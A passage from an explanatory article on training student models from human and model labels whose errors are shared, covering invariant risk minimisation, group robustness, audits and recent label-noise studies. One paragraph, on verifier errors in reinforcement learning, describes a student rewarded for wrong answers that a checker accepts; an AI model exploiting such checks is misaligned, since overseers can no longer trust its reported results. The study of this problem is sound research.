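Ordinary training averages the two sets of labels, which halves any bias that only one supervisor has. A student that kept only the weights shared by both supervisors would remove those biases completely. But the bias towards familiar advice is as stable across the two supervisors as the link to a dangerous dose, so there is no way to tell from the labels which of the two is a mistake.

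If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared error against the truth is 0.25 for either supervisor alone. It falls to 0.205 with ordinary training and to 0.16 with the stable weights. All of the 0.16 comes from the shared bias.

Even removing the separate biases is harder than the table suggests. In this example, the rule from ordinary training also has a slope of zero for both supervisors, so the practical version of invariant risk minimisation would accept it. Checking each feature's weight separately would expose the difference, but real text doesn't come with a list of the relevant features. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and can do worse than ordinary training. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes a related failure, where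 a solution matches the invariant rule on nearly all the training data but behaves like a rule from ordinary training on sufficiently different data.

Group robustness has a different aim, which is to minimise the error of whichever group does worst:

minimise the largest of (error in group 1, error in group 2, ...)

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) applies this to neural networks. The method can help when the student would otherwise neglect a rare kind of item whose labels are correct. But if the groups are the two supervisors, it favors a compromise between them. The rule from ordinary training has a squared error of 0.045 against each supervisor's labels, while the rule with only the stable weights has 0.09. Group robustness would select the first rule, which keeps half of each supervisor's separate bias.

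*The Invariant Ground Truth of Affect* (2022) applies a related method to human annotators. It compares how different annotators' emotion labels relate to the features of what they are judging, and discards annotators who differ from the majority. If most annotators share a bias, the method may discard the one without it.

### Why some labels have to come from elsewhere

Li and Cai prove more generally that differences between supervisors do not reveal an error they share. If two thermometers both read 2 degrees too high, comparing them can't show it, and neither can taking more readings from them. Li and Cai also show that a modest number of correct labels can be enough to decide how much weight to give each supervisor, but reweighting, like averaging, leaves a shared error in place.

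The same problem arises in reinforcement learning. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the feedback a student gets during training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers that a checker accepts. They separately audit whether answers are correct, and use the results to make accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely. This works only if the correction outweighs the checker's rewards for wrong answers.

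A small audit can at least estimate how often the agreed labels are wrong. In the earlier example with a φ of 0.4, checking a random sample of 200 agreed labels would find about 26 errors and give the error rate to within about 5 percentage points. The auditor has to use evidence that neither supervisor relied on, such as a drug's measured effects.

### How little research has used mixed labels

No published experiment seems to have trained comparable student models on human labels, model labels and a mixture of the two, then checked which shared errors each one learned. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) describes even the errors in model labels alone as largely unexplored, and as more dependent on context than other label noise.

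In the closest test of training on both kinds of labels, *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) replaced some of a model's labels with reference labels. They trained RoBERTa to classify four kinds of text. For political manifestos, it reached 83.6% accuracy with reference labels and 71.5% with labels from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The classifiers trained on model labels also stopped improving earlier as the researchers added data. Adding more model labels reduces the errors caused by a small sample, but not the difference between those labels and the truth.

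Replacing the labels Qwen was least sure about did not improve average accuracy on the manifestos, which was 71.1%. Replacing the labels that changed when the researchers used different examples in the prompt raised it to 81.6%. This suggests that a model's confidence can be a poor guide to which of its labels need a human check. The two methods may have replaced different numbers of labels, so the results don't show which is more efficient.

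However, the replacement labels were the same kind of reference labels that the researchers used to score the student. The experiment therefore tests the effect of correcting some of a model's labels, not the effect of adding a person's own mistakes.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* combines human and model judgement in reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on human preferences scores most answers, and a stronger language model judges the ones the reward model is unsure about. If the reward model is confident in a mistake it learned from people, the system won't consult the judge.

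Most other evidence about several supervisors comes from models standing in for people. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, trained a series of weak models, each concentrating on the earlier ones' errors, and combined them to label harder questions for a stronger student. The student improved by up to 3.2%. The researchers compare the weak models to human specialists in different fields, but the models all learned from the same limited set of easy questions, so they may share more errors than real specialists would.

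A direct test would need human and model labels for the same training items. It would also need separate test items with answers established independently of both sets of labels, because an answer key with the same bias would hide the shared errors.
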